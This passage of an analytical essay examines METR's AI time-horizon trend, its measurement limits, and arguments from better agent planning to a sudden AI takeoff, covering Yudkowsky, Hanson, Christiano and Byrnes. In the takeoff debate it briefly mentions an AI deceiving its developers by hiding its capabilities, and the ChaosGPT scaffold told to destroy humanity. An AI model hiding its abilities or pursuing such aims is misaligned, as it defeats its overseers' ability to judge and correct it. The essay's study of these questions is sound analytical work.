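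The curve is a logistic one. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and a larger $\beta$ means that success falls off more steeply with length. At 50% success the left side is zero, and at 80% it is $\ln 4$, which gives

$$T_{50}=2^{\alpha/\beta},\qquad T_{80}=2^{(\alpha-\ln 4)/\beta}$$

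A model with $\alpha=4.2$ and $\beta=0.6$, for example, has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes.

METR's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not to how long the agent works. Someone who already knew the project would need less time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

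### From minutes to a working week

METR's estimates for some of the leading models are as follows:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
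| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

(METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the first five rows aren't perfectly comparable with the last two.)

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled more than seven times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. The longer trend is slower. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Over a year, these doubling times would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively.

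Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old collection, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. But growth was faster in the later years on both collections, so the acceleration is probably real.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions. METR leaves out failed human attempts, for instance, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a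 factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies all task times by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data. If so, the long tasks are longer than METR thinks, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

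### Where the tests stopped measuring

The intervals in the last rows of the table are wide because, by early 2026, METR had few tasks that the models in those rows usually fail. It needs plenty of such tasks to find where a model fails half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. With so few long tasks, one or two extra successes can move a horizon considerably. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on this collection are unreliable.

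In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take that figure literally, given the uncertainty in the estimate, but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

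In November, METR published new results based on longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is at the top of the range Cotra had considered likely.

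The new tasks can tell the best models apart again, but most of the human completion times are estimates too. If experts tend to overestimate the times for the longest tasks most, the doubling time will look shorter than it is. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. They warn that there may be another flat stretch among longer tasks, which would make a small improvement look like a breakthrough.

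### How much of the trend is planning

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the measure, observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill for single steps. If that was right, much of the increase in task length since then should come from better planning and execution. METR's example of a proper long task, debugging a complex system, also requires both. Each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

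However, a task can take people a long time for reasons that have little to do with planning. Suppose a freelancer needs six hours to repair the shop's slow sales program and spends five of them reading the code and learning how its database works. A model that learned about that database in training and can read the code in seconds may have only an hour's worth of difficult decisions left. METR says agents are fast partly because they need to look up fewer things and often write code in one go. A model with more knowledge can therefore get a longer horizon without planning any better.

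Practice on similar tasks has the same effect. *How to game the METR plot* argues that many of the tasks that determined the horizons of 2025 models were either machine learning exercises or cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden code. AI companies train their models heavily on this kind of work, mainly because customers want it. On such tasks, an agent may be following a procedure it has practised instead of planning.

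Knowledge and recipes probably don't explain the whole trend. A model that knew every fact but couldn't adjust its plan would get stuck on the longer debugging tasks, and models increasingly finish them. But METR's method doesn't separate planning from knowledge and recipes, so a doubling of the horizon doesn't show that planning ability has doubled. Tests with unfamiliar rules, like the renamed puzzles, are better evidence about planning, although they are much less like real work.

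### Passing the tests and doing the job

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions, require no cooperation with other people, and can be scored by a program. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on the messier tasks, and in later work agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole product instead of relying on automatic checks.

A March 2026 study by METR, summarised in its *Notes*, shows that automatic checks can miss flaws that matter to a project's maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real open-source software projects, in which an agent writes a change to the code and passes if the project's tests succeed. Maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the tests. For instance, a change might repair the sales summary and pass every test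 but make the rest of the program harder to maintain.

This has a large effect on the horizon. If maintainers reject half of all passing work regardless of its length, an agent has to pass the tests every time to have even a 50% chance of producing something acceptable. That is probably too pessimistic for agents in practice, because it gives them no chance to revise their code after review, as a human programmer would. METR concludes only that a naive reading of benchmark scores can overstate the usefulness of an agent that gets no such feedback or further help.

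### Four patterns to watch for

Someone looking for signs of an unusually fast gain in planning could watch for four changes in these measurements:

| Pattern | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times keep getting shorter | Progress on checkable technical work is speeding up | Whether AI is causing the speed-up, and whether it will last |
| The 80% horizon catches up with the 50% horizon | Agents fail less often on tasks within their range | Whether they plan better or just catch more mistakes |
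| Untidy tasks and other fields show the same gains | The ability is general | Whether agents can choose good research questions |
| Horizons lengthen at constant cost | Agents achieve more with the same money | Whether better planning or cheaper chips made the difference |

**Shorter doubling times** are the only one of these changes that has clearly happened, and the evidence suggests a single drop rather than a continuing decline. The doubling time fell from about seven months to between three and four and a half, depending on the tasks and years included. METR's November 2026 results are in the same range, at 3.6 months. If the doubling time were still shrinking, it should have been clearly lower by then, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

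The growth of reinforcement learning is one likely cause of the step. Companies used little computing power for it before 2024 and then increased the amount very quickly, which they could do only until it became a large share of their total spending. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this would be a one-time effect and would move the old trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates a larger gain. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven make the horizon about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been, which is equal to about two years of progress at the old rate. The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results don't show one yet, which is some evidence that the boost was not about to run out.

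The 80% horizon is still much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at GPT-5's release that the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with about four times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about ten times for Opus 4.6. At face value, agents have started to succeed at much longer tasks without becoming equally dependable on shorter ones.

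But the gap is a poor measure of dependability in general because of the same curve fitting that exaggerated it for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) explains in a note on the limits of its method that a model can get better at very hard tasks and still end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

METR has also tried a version of the curve with the same slope $\beta$ for every model. In that version

$$\frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}}=2^{\ln 4/\beta}$$

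is the same for all models, so neither horizon can ever catch up with the other. Nguyen and Fithian checked how well each version predicted results on tasks that hadn't been used to fit it, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. Much of the apparent difference between models is therefore probably noise. A real improvement in dependability would be easier to see in repeated runs of many tasks that are well within a model's range.

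**Gains in other fields** have been very uneven. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In some fields the measure hardly works. On questions about videos, for example, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed.

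Models are further behind on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task from the November update in which models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models had made some progress, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

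AI companies' own data also suggest a large gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's employees had given to agents. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That puts their 50% horizon on real research work at a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

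The gap is even wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that real-world 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The same models' estimated horizons on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

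The exact ratios are somewhat doubtful, partly because Naam compares the companies' data with values inferred from a general index of AI ability, not with METR's measurements of those models. Critics of the comparison have also objected that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. If 15% are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon very short. But impossible tasks can't easily explain why the agents finish fewer than half of the jobs that take two to four hours. METR's chart almost certainly overstates how much ordinary research work an agent can take over.

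**Constant cost** is the hardest pattern to check. METR gives a model enough tokens to do its best, so its main chart doesn't show whether a longer horizon came from a better model or a more expensive run. *METR Time Horizons* points out that training compute grew three- to fourfold a year both before and after 2024, so the faster progress didn't require faster growth in training compute. That comparison leaves out spending on running the models, which Ord considers a main driver of the recent gains. Udinmwen reports that some researchers now spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

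A longer horizon is useful even if it costs more, especially to a company that would otherwise need several engineers. But improvement that depends on ever-higher spending can't continue for long. Progress is more lasting when an agent can complete longer tasks on the same budget. METR has begun to compare measures of ability that account for spending, which should make it easier to distinguish these two kinds of improvement.

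### Why an exponential trend isn't a takeoff

The explosive-looking exponential curve in task length depends on the choice of units, and a steadily halving error rate is enough to produce it. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use human time as its unit. On that scale the models followed a nearly straight line, almost exactly as they do on METR's chart, where each doubling of task length takes up equal space. The same results can therefore be described as exponential growth in task length or as steady growth in ability, and neither description is more correct.

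The trend also doesn't show what is driving it. METR calculates horizons without using release dates and fits the exponential line afterwards. For most of the period covered, training compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. The regular doubling of horizons could therefore have come just from companies buying more chips, rather than from self-sustaining acceleration in which AI contributes to its own improvement.

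Nor does a longer horizon translate directly into faster research. METR's note on limitations explains that this would require knowing how long people spend instructing an agent, waiting for it and checking its work. Suppose a researcher has an eight-hour task and needs one hour to describe it to an agent and another to check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time the researcher spends is

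$$2+8(1-p)\text{ hours},$$

where $p$ is the agent's chance of success. With $p=0.5$ this is six hours, a speed-up of only a third. With $p=0.9$ it is 2.8 hours, and even a perfect agent can't bring it below two. To make the researcher more than four times as fast, the agent would have to need less instruction and checking, and a longer horizon doesn't guarantee that.

Still, if growth continues exponentially from a 40-hour week, doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, or a working year, in mid-2028. With the old seven-month doubling time, they would reach it in early 2030. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizons of around six months would let AI companies do research about twice as fast, and that the curve would then start to bend upward. METR's chart would show this bend only if the doubling time kept shrinking, and so far it has dropped once and then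 stayed roughly the same.

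## The argument from better planning to a sudden takeoff

So far, gradual gains in planning have produced gradual gains in what agents can do. People who expect a sudden takeoff think this will change once AI can do the work of improving AI. Most of their arguments are older than language models, and planning barely comes up in them, so this section starts with the original claims.

### Good's machine and the 2008 debate

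In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called the first machine far better than people at every intellectual activity "the last invention that man need ever make". He argued that such a machine would also be better at designing machines, so it could start a series of ever better ones.

It is hard to dispute that a machine that surpasses people at everything could design a better one. But Good didn't say how much better each machine would be or how long the next design would take. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the machines would keep getting better forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. Good's argument also skips the stage before such a machine exists, when better planning might matter.

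In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) summarized Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in which a machine can redesign itself far more thoroughly than a person can and improves faster as it gets smarter. On this view, a single computer could within a few days go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky's own explanation concerns what does the improving. People invented writing, science and computers, but always with the same kind of brain, which none of these inventions redesigned. An AI that rewrites its own program would improve the very thing that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows in a straight line. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets exponential growth, because the rate of growth now depends on the total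 so far:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=m\quad\text{becomes}\quad\frac{dy}{dt}=my$$

Yudkowsky didn't think an equation like this could describe a real AI. He also expected the feedback to die out below some threshold, as it does in a self-optimising compiler. He compared this threshold to the one in a nuclear chain reaction. Over 10,000 rounds, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to two or three if each leads to 0.9994 new ones on average, but grow to about 400,000 if each leads to 1.0006.

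The main evidence that AI could get past the threshold came from evolution. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and building one doesn't take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. So better brains apparently didn't become drastically harder for evolution to find, at least up to the human level. This is reasonable evidence about evolution's search, but the search for better AI may get harder much sooner or much later.

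Hanson replied that being able to change your own design doesn't give you the wisdom to change it usefully. In a later essay he compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got thousands of details right, and argued that no theory of cities would suddenly make one vastly better than the rest. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes Hanson as also arguing that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance.

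Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted language models very well. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning generalised sooner than he had argued to Hanson, and it did so without any AI rewriting its own code. Hanson's picture of many separately built parts doesn't fit either, since one kind of network, trained in much the same way, now writes essays, repairs software and proves theorems. Hanson looks closer to right so far on whether a single project would leave the others behind, because several companies have stayed fairly close to each other.

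### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they build the real thing. AI that is fairly good at research should therefore come before AI that is extremely good at it, and would already transform the economy. Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. His definition still has world output doubling in four years, compared with about 25 at present, according to Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

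When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions would come first but denied that they had to matter. The first nuclear reactor to go critical had been almost critical only an hour earlier. Chimpanzees have nearly all of humans' brain machinery, yet they have made no progress towards spaceflight. Regulators could also keep useful AI off the market, and an AI that wanted to deceive its developers could hide what it could do. In either case, economic statistics might show little until it was too late.

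Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. But AI companies are trying to make their products useful, so they should find the easy improvements early. Alexander illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because it had neglected something obvious. Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't carry much weight, which seems right.

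The reactor analogy is a better argument because feedback can have a threshold, but crossing it doesn't by itself make growth fast. If each neutron leads to an average of 1.0006 new ones, their number doubles in about 1,155 rounds. Rounds in a reactor are so short that this takes minutes. If each round of AI improvement required a three-month training run, doubling with the same feedback would take almost 290 years. A sudden takeoff therefore needs feedback well above the threshold or very short rounds.

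Yudkowsky did expect short rounds. Alexander quotes an example from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which minds that run a million times as fast as ours do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if they still took 18 months to design the next generation of chips. Alexander agrees that they would be quicker, but expects other inputs to limit progress at such speeds.

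Events since 2021 mostly fit Christiano's account. Coding assistants of modest ability arrived years before anything that could run a research project. Christiano also expected AI to attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, while Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical, and companies now spend that much. On the other hand, Yudkowsky had given AI slightly better odds than Christiano had of soon winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models reached gold-medal scores there in 2025. None of this settles their main disagreement, because Yudkowsky also expects fairly steady progress right up to the jump.

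### Speed, continuity and locality

Debates about AI takeoff often conflate three questions: how fast AI improves, whether it improves smoothly or in jumps, and whether one project leaves all the others behind.

| | Speed | Continuity | One project far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Weeks or hours | A jump once self-improvement passes a threshold | Yes |
| Hanson | The economy might double every month | Many separate innovations add up | No |
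| Christiano | A few years | Continuous acceleration | Probably not |

Hanson's entry under speed reflects his estimate that the economy could double about every month after the next major transition. He based this on economic growth after earlier transitions such as farming and industry. He objected to FOOM mainly because he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

A takeoff can be continuous and still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no gaps. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected AI well beyond human ability to follow within another year.

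Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what one measures. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers report a small improvement on some test when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

Speed also affects locality. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable. But if the competitor can copy new ideas quickly enough to stay only six weeks behind, the leader's AI is a little under three times as capable, even with monthly doubling. So a fast takeoff makes it easier for one project to pull away, but doesn't guarantee that one will.

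### A version based on planning

None of these authors made planning the centre of the argument. A version that does could go like this:

1. Language-model agents keep getting better at planning.
2. Planning is the main ability they lack for doing AI research.
3. Once their planning is good enough, they can do that research themselves.
4. Their discoveries speed up further discoveries by more than enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.
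5. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take, stops this early.

If all five are true, a modest final improvement in planning could trigger a takeoff. Anyone arguing for FOOM in its strongest sense would also have to show that no competitor could keep up.

METR's time horizons support premise 1, although they also reflect better knowledge and more reliable execution. Premise 3 depends on how well agents do in real research, premise 4 on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and premise 5 on chips, experiments and other physical limits. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. A sudden takeoff could be more likely than that, because it may also happen in other ways.

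Premise 2 connects gradual improvement with a sudden result. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent's research output is proportional to its weakest ability, and that the agent scores 2 for planning and 8 for everything else. Raising its planning score to 8 would quadruple its output. But if it scored only 3 for judging research ideas, the same improvement in planning would raise its output by only 50%. Even in the first case, improving planning beyond 8 would not increase output further. Gaining a missing ability can therefore explain a burst of progress, but a takeoff that continues after the burst still requires premises 4 and 5.

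### Abilities waiting to be used

People who study AI risk call this kind of unused reserve an overhang. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a resource overhang as a bucket of resources behind a locked door, all available as soon as someone opens the door. Computing power that nobody yet knows how to use well would be an example.

*LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (Larks, 2024) applied the idea to language models. In Larks's version, planning is part of the reserve, and the missing piece is an AI with goals of its own. Language models were already getting good at planning and forecasting but mostly weren't pursuing goals. People had once hoped that the first goal-seeking AI would start out unskilled, giving everyone time to learn how to handle it. An AI that could ask a language model for a plan might skip that stage.

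Larks considered whether it might be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning models, to keep the gap from growing. One commenter objected that people who open a path to dangerous AI can't expect everyone else to stop when they do. Another preferred to prohibit goal-maximising agents and rely on language models with scaffolds.

Premise 2 reverses the roles by treating a model's broad knowledge as the unused resource and planning as the missing part. This seemed natural in 2023, when GPT-4 could explain tax law and write a working program but couldn't reliably complete several hours of work on its own.

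### AutoGPT

In the spring of 2023, many people hoped that a simple scaffold, a program built around a language model, would be enough to draw out abilities the model already had. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, which had GPT-4 break a goal into tasks, decide which to do first, carry them out and add new ones. It could also browse the web and store its results in an external memory. AutoGPT soon became the most popular project on GitHub. Some of its supporters expected large jumps in ability once people had fixed the obvious problems with memory and focus, and a few thought that general AI was close.

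AutoGPT accomplished very little. It went off on tangents, left work half-finished and got stuck in loops. Market research was one of the few uses people reported, and GPT-4 could do much of that without the scaffold. Somebody also set up a version called ChaosGPT with instructions to destroy humanity, but it was harmless because it was just as ineffective.

In hindsight, AutoGPT required more than GPT-4 could do. METR later estimated GPT-4's 50% time horizon at about three and a half minutes. AutoGPT could divide a day's work into pieces that short, but it relied on GPT-4 to choose the pieces and notice when one had gone wrong. Agents became useful gradually over the following years, as companies trained models on longer tasks. Better scaffolds helped, but mainly with models that could use them, as in the PDDLCoder experiments.

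So GPT-4 did not have much untapped ability that adding a loop and a memory could unlock. This counts against the hopes of 2023 but is weaker evidence against premise 2, because AutoGPT gave GPT-4 a chance to plan without making it better at planning.

Some people who worried about AI risk had welcomed AutoGPT for a different reason. They thought companies would turn language models into agents sooner or later, and that it was safer to do so while the models were weak. Otherwise the first real agents might appear suddenly and be highly capable. This reasoning has held up well. Agents and models have improved together, and most early failures did little harm.

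### A 2023 model with perfect planning

A thought experiment tests premise 2 more directly than AutoGPT did. Suppose someone had given GPT-4 perfect planning in 2023 and changed nothing else. In any situation, it would have chosen the actions with the best expected result, given its own beliefs about their effects.

With perfect planning, GPT-4 should have solved nearly all of PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems, most of which it failed. It would also have stopped repeating the same steps, backed up files before changing them and tested each edit before making the next. Repairing nine out of ten mistakes would have let it finish jobs about ten times as long. AutoGPT might then have been a good office assistant.

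AI research would have been harder. A company might have two ideas for improving how it trains its models, each of which would take a month of computing time to test. If GPT-4 believed that the first had a 30% chance of working and the second 10%, but the true figures were the other way round, perfect planning would lead it to test the first, which would be the right decision given its beliefs. It would also start with small experiments where it could, but it would have to know which of their results still hold in a large model. Perfect planning doesn't supply this kind of knowledge, which researchers call taste or judgement.

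A good reply is that an agent that planned perfectly would notice that its estimates were poor and try to improve them. It could read papers, compare its past predictions with the results, or collect better data to train a successor. Similarly, a person with average knowledge and superb planning would study before starting a hard project. In this respect planning is more important than most other abilities, because an agent can use it to acquire them.

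But acquiring them takes time. The agent would have to run real experiments to find out what works, and GPT-4 couldn't permanently learn from the results without further training, so it would have to rely on notes. The result would most likely be something like a tireless, well-organised junior researcher, which would have been extremely valuable in 2023 but wouldn't obviously have started an explosion.

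The thought experiment also shows that "planning" is ambiguous in this argument. It can mean choosing well among actions whose effects one can predict, or it can include predicting effects that nobody knows yet. The argument needs both premises to be about the same ability. With the broad meaning, premise 2 is close to true, since a model that could foresee which experiments would succeed would lack very little as a researcher. But the evidence for premise 1 is then much weaker, because the agent knows every effect in advance in formal puzzles and can find out within minutes in most of METR's tasks. With the narrow meaning, the evidence for premise 1 is good, but premise 2 looks false because models also lack judgement.

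### Whether human writing sets a limit

Another objection to a sudden takeoff based on language models is that they learn mostly from text written by people. A larger model may imitate an average person almost perfectly without becoming any smarter than one. It may be able to extrapolate somewhat beyond the best human writers, but nobody has written text far above their level. To go further, AI would have to produce that text itself and train the next generation of models on it.

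The computation this requires could grow quickly. Suppose each generation is to be $k$ times as capable as the last, which takes a network $k$ times as large. Under the usual rules for training language models, the larger network also needs about $k$ times as much text. Each page takes about $k$ times as much computation to produce, because a larger model has to write it, so the total computation needed to produce the text rises by a factor of $k^2$. If the available computing power rises only by a factor of $k$, each generation takes $k$ times as long as the one before. With $k=2$ and a first generation of one year, the next three take two, four and eight years, so progress slows down instead of accelerating as it would in a FOOM.

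The calculation depends on several doubtful assumptions. Nobody knows whether a network twice as large is twice as capable in any useful sense, and later models might learn more from the same amount of text. Predicting human writing also requires more than a model of humans. For instance, a model could better predict the results in a physics paper if it understood physics better than the physicists who wrote the paper.

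The most important exception is work that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, because a model can learn from its own successful attempts without human-written answers. AI companies have relied heavily on this kind of training since 2024. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, which shows that human writing no longer limits what models can do in mathematics.

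Planning may still be a limit where checking is slow or a matter of opinion, as with the AI tests that METR asked models to design. Such work includes much of the judgement that GPT-4 would have lacked. AI research involves both this work and work that a computer can check, so whether progress on the checkable work is enough for a takeoff depends on how much of the research it makes up.

### A takeoff from a different kind of AI

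Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, rejects premises 2 and 3 for language models but still expects a sudden takeoff. He thinks that no amount of training or scaffolding will enable language models to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people can do this, and human brains hardly changed as people went from hunting to building rockets. Byrnes infers from this that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a general method of learning that researchers haven't found yet.

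On this view, language models improve smoothly because they start by imitating people, which makes them useful early but slow to improve afterwards. An AI built on the undiscovered method would have to work out nearly everything for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for a long time, but once it could reach human understanding on its own, it could go past that level with little extra work.

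Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. Training might need no more than a single gaming graphics card. The AI could then also improve itself, but this would only shorten an already very short takeoff.

Christiano's argument applies here too. If such a powerful method existed, we would expect someone to have found it, or at least to have built weaker versions that were useful. Byrnes replies that people occasionally miss valuable ideas for years, as they did with wheels on suitcases. He also asks what would hold the new kind of AI back for years between its first successes and superintelligence, and can't think of anything. That is a fair challenge, but the bottlenecks of a technology are hard to foresee before anyone has built it.

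Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved when he was writing, to show that a problem can stay open for a long time even if it has an elegant solution. That point still holds now that the hypothesis has been proved. But the proof is hard to reconcile with his prediction that language models will remain ordinary research aids, like search engines or programming libraries, and so is the growth of METR's time horizons to about a working week. The bankruptcies in CEO-Bench fit his view better, since running a company is the kind of project he thinks language models can't manage.

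Steady progress in language models isn't evidence for or against the other half of Byrnes's view, because he expects the new method to attract little attention until shortly before the takeoff. METR's chart would show no sign of the takeoff in advance. A small system that quickly mastered unfamiliar skills from very little data would be a more relevant sign.

Language-model agents might also find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts they will, but if they do, and he is right about the method, gradual gains in planning could lead to a very sudden takeoff. This could happen even if the agents' own abilities never grew explosively, because they would only have to become good enough at research to make one discovery.

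## How much of AI research AI can plan and carry out

A takeoff that begins with a single discovery needs agents good enough at research to make that discovery. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers a useful scale for judging this ability, based on how the company gives its staff more responsibility over time. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next.

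In AI research these become execution, design and judgement. All of them involve planning, but they differ in how much of the problem someone has already defined for the agent, and in how long it takes to find out whether a choice was good:

| Kind of work | Example | What the agent receives | Typical wait for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make this training code run faster | A goal, a method of working and an automatic check | Minutes |
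| Design | Find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one | A goal and a way to score results | Hours or days |
| Judgement | Decide whether that problem deserves a year of work | Neither a goal nor a score | Months or years |

### Carrying out a specified experiment

Anthropic's test with training code involves almost only execution, because the company sets the goal and the measure of success beforehand. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

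Anthropic points out that the possible speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so this result doesn't mean that it can now train its models 52 times as fast. Removing all the avoidable running time makes a program 50 times as fast if 98% of the time was avoidable, but only 1.1 times as fast if engineers had already tuned the program until 10% was avoidable. Real training code is probably closer to the second case. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites a 23% speed-up that Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve found in one important piece of the code that trains Gemini.

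The comparison with a person is also a bit uneven, since someone given a week would presumably get well past 4 times. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all took the same test, and it shows a very large improvement over 11 months.

Agents can also handle less tidy work. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years.

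These are individual successes, and a company is likely to pick good examples. More broadly, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That figure may somewhat overstate Claude's ability, because another copy of Claude graded the sessions and employees learn over time which jobs to give it. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the first half of 2026.

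Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Impossible assignments may explain some of the agents' failures in everyday work at OpenAI, but they can't explain the failures on these tasks, because people can complete them.

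Execution already makes up a large part of what AI companies do, and agents do much of it. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. (How much this speeds up AI progress as a whole is a separate question, since people and chips can hold up other parts of the work.)

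### Designing experiments for a given goal

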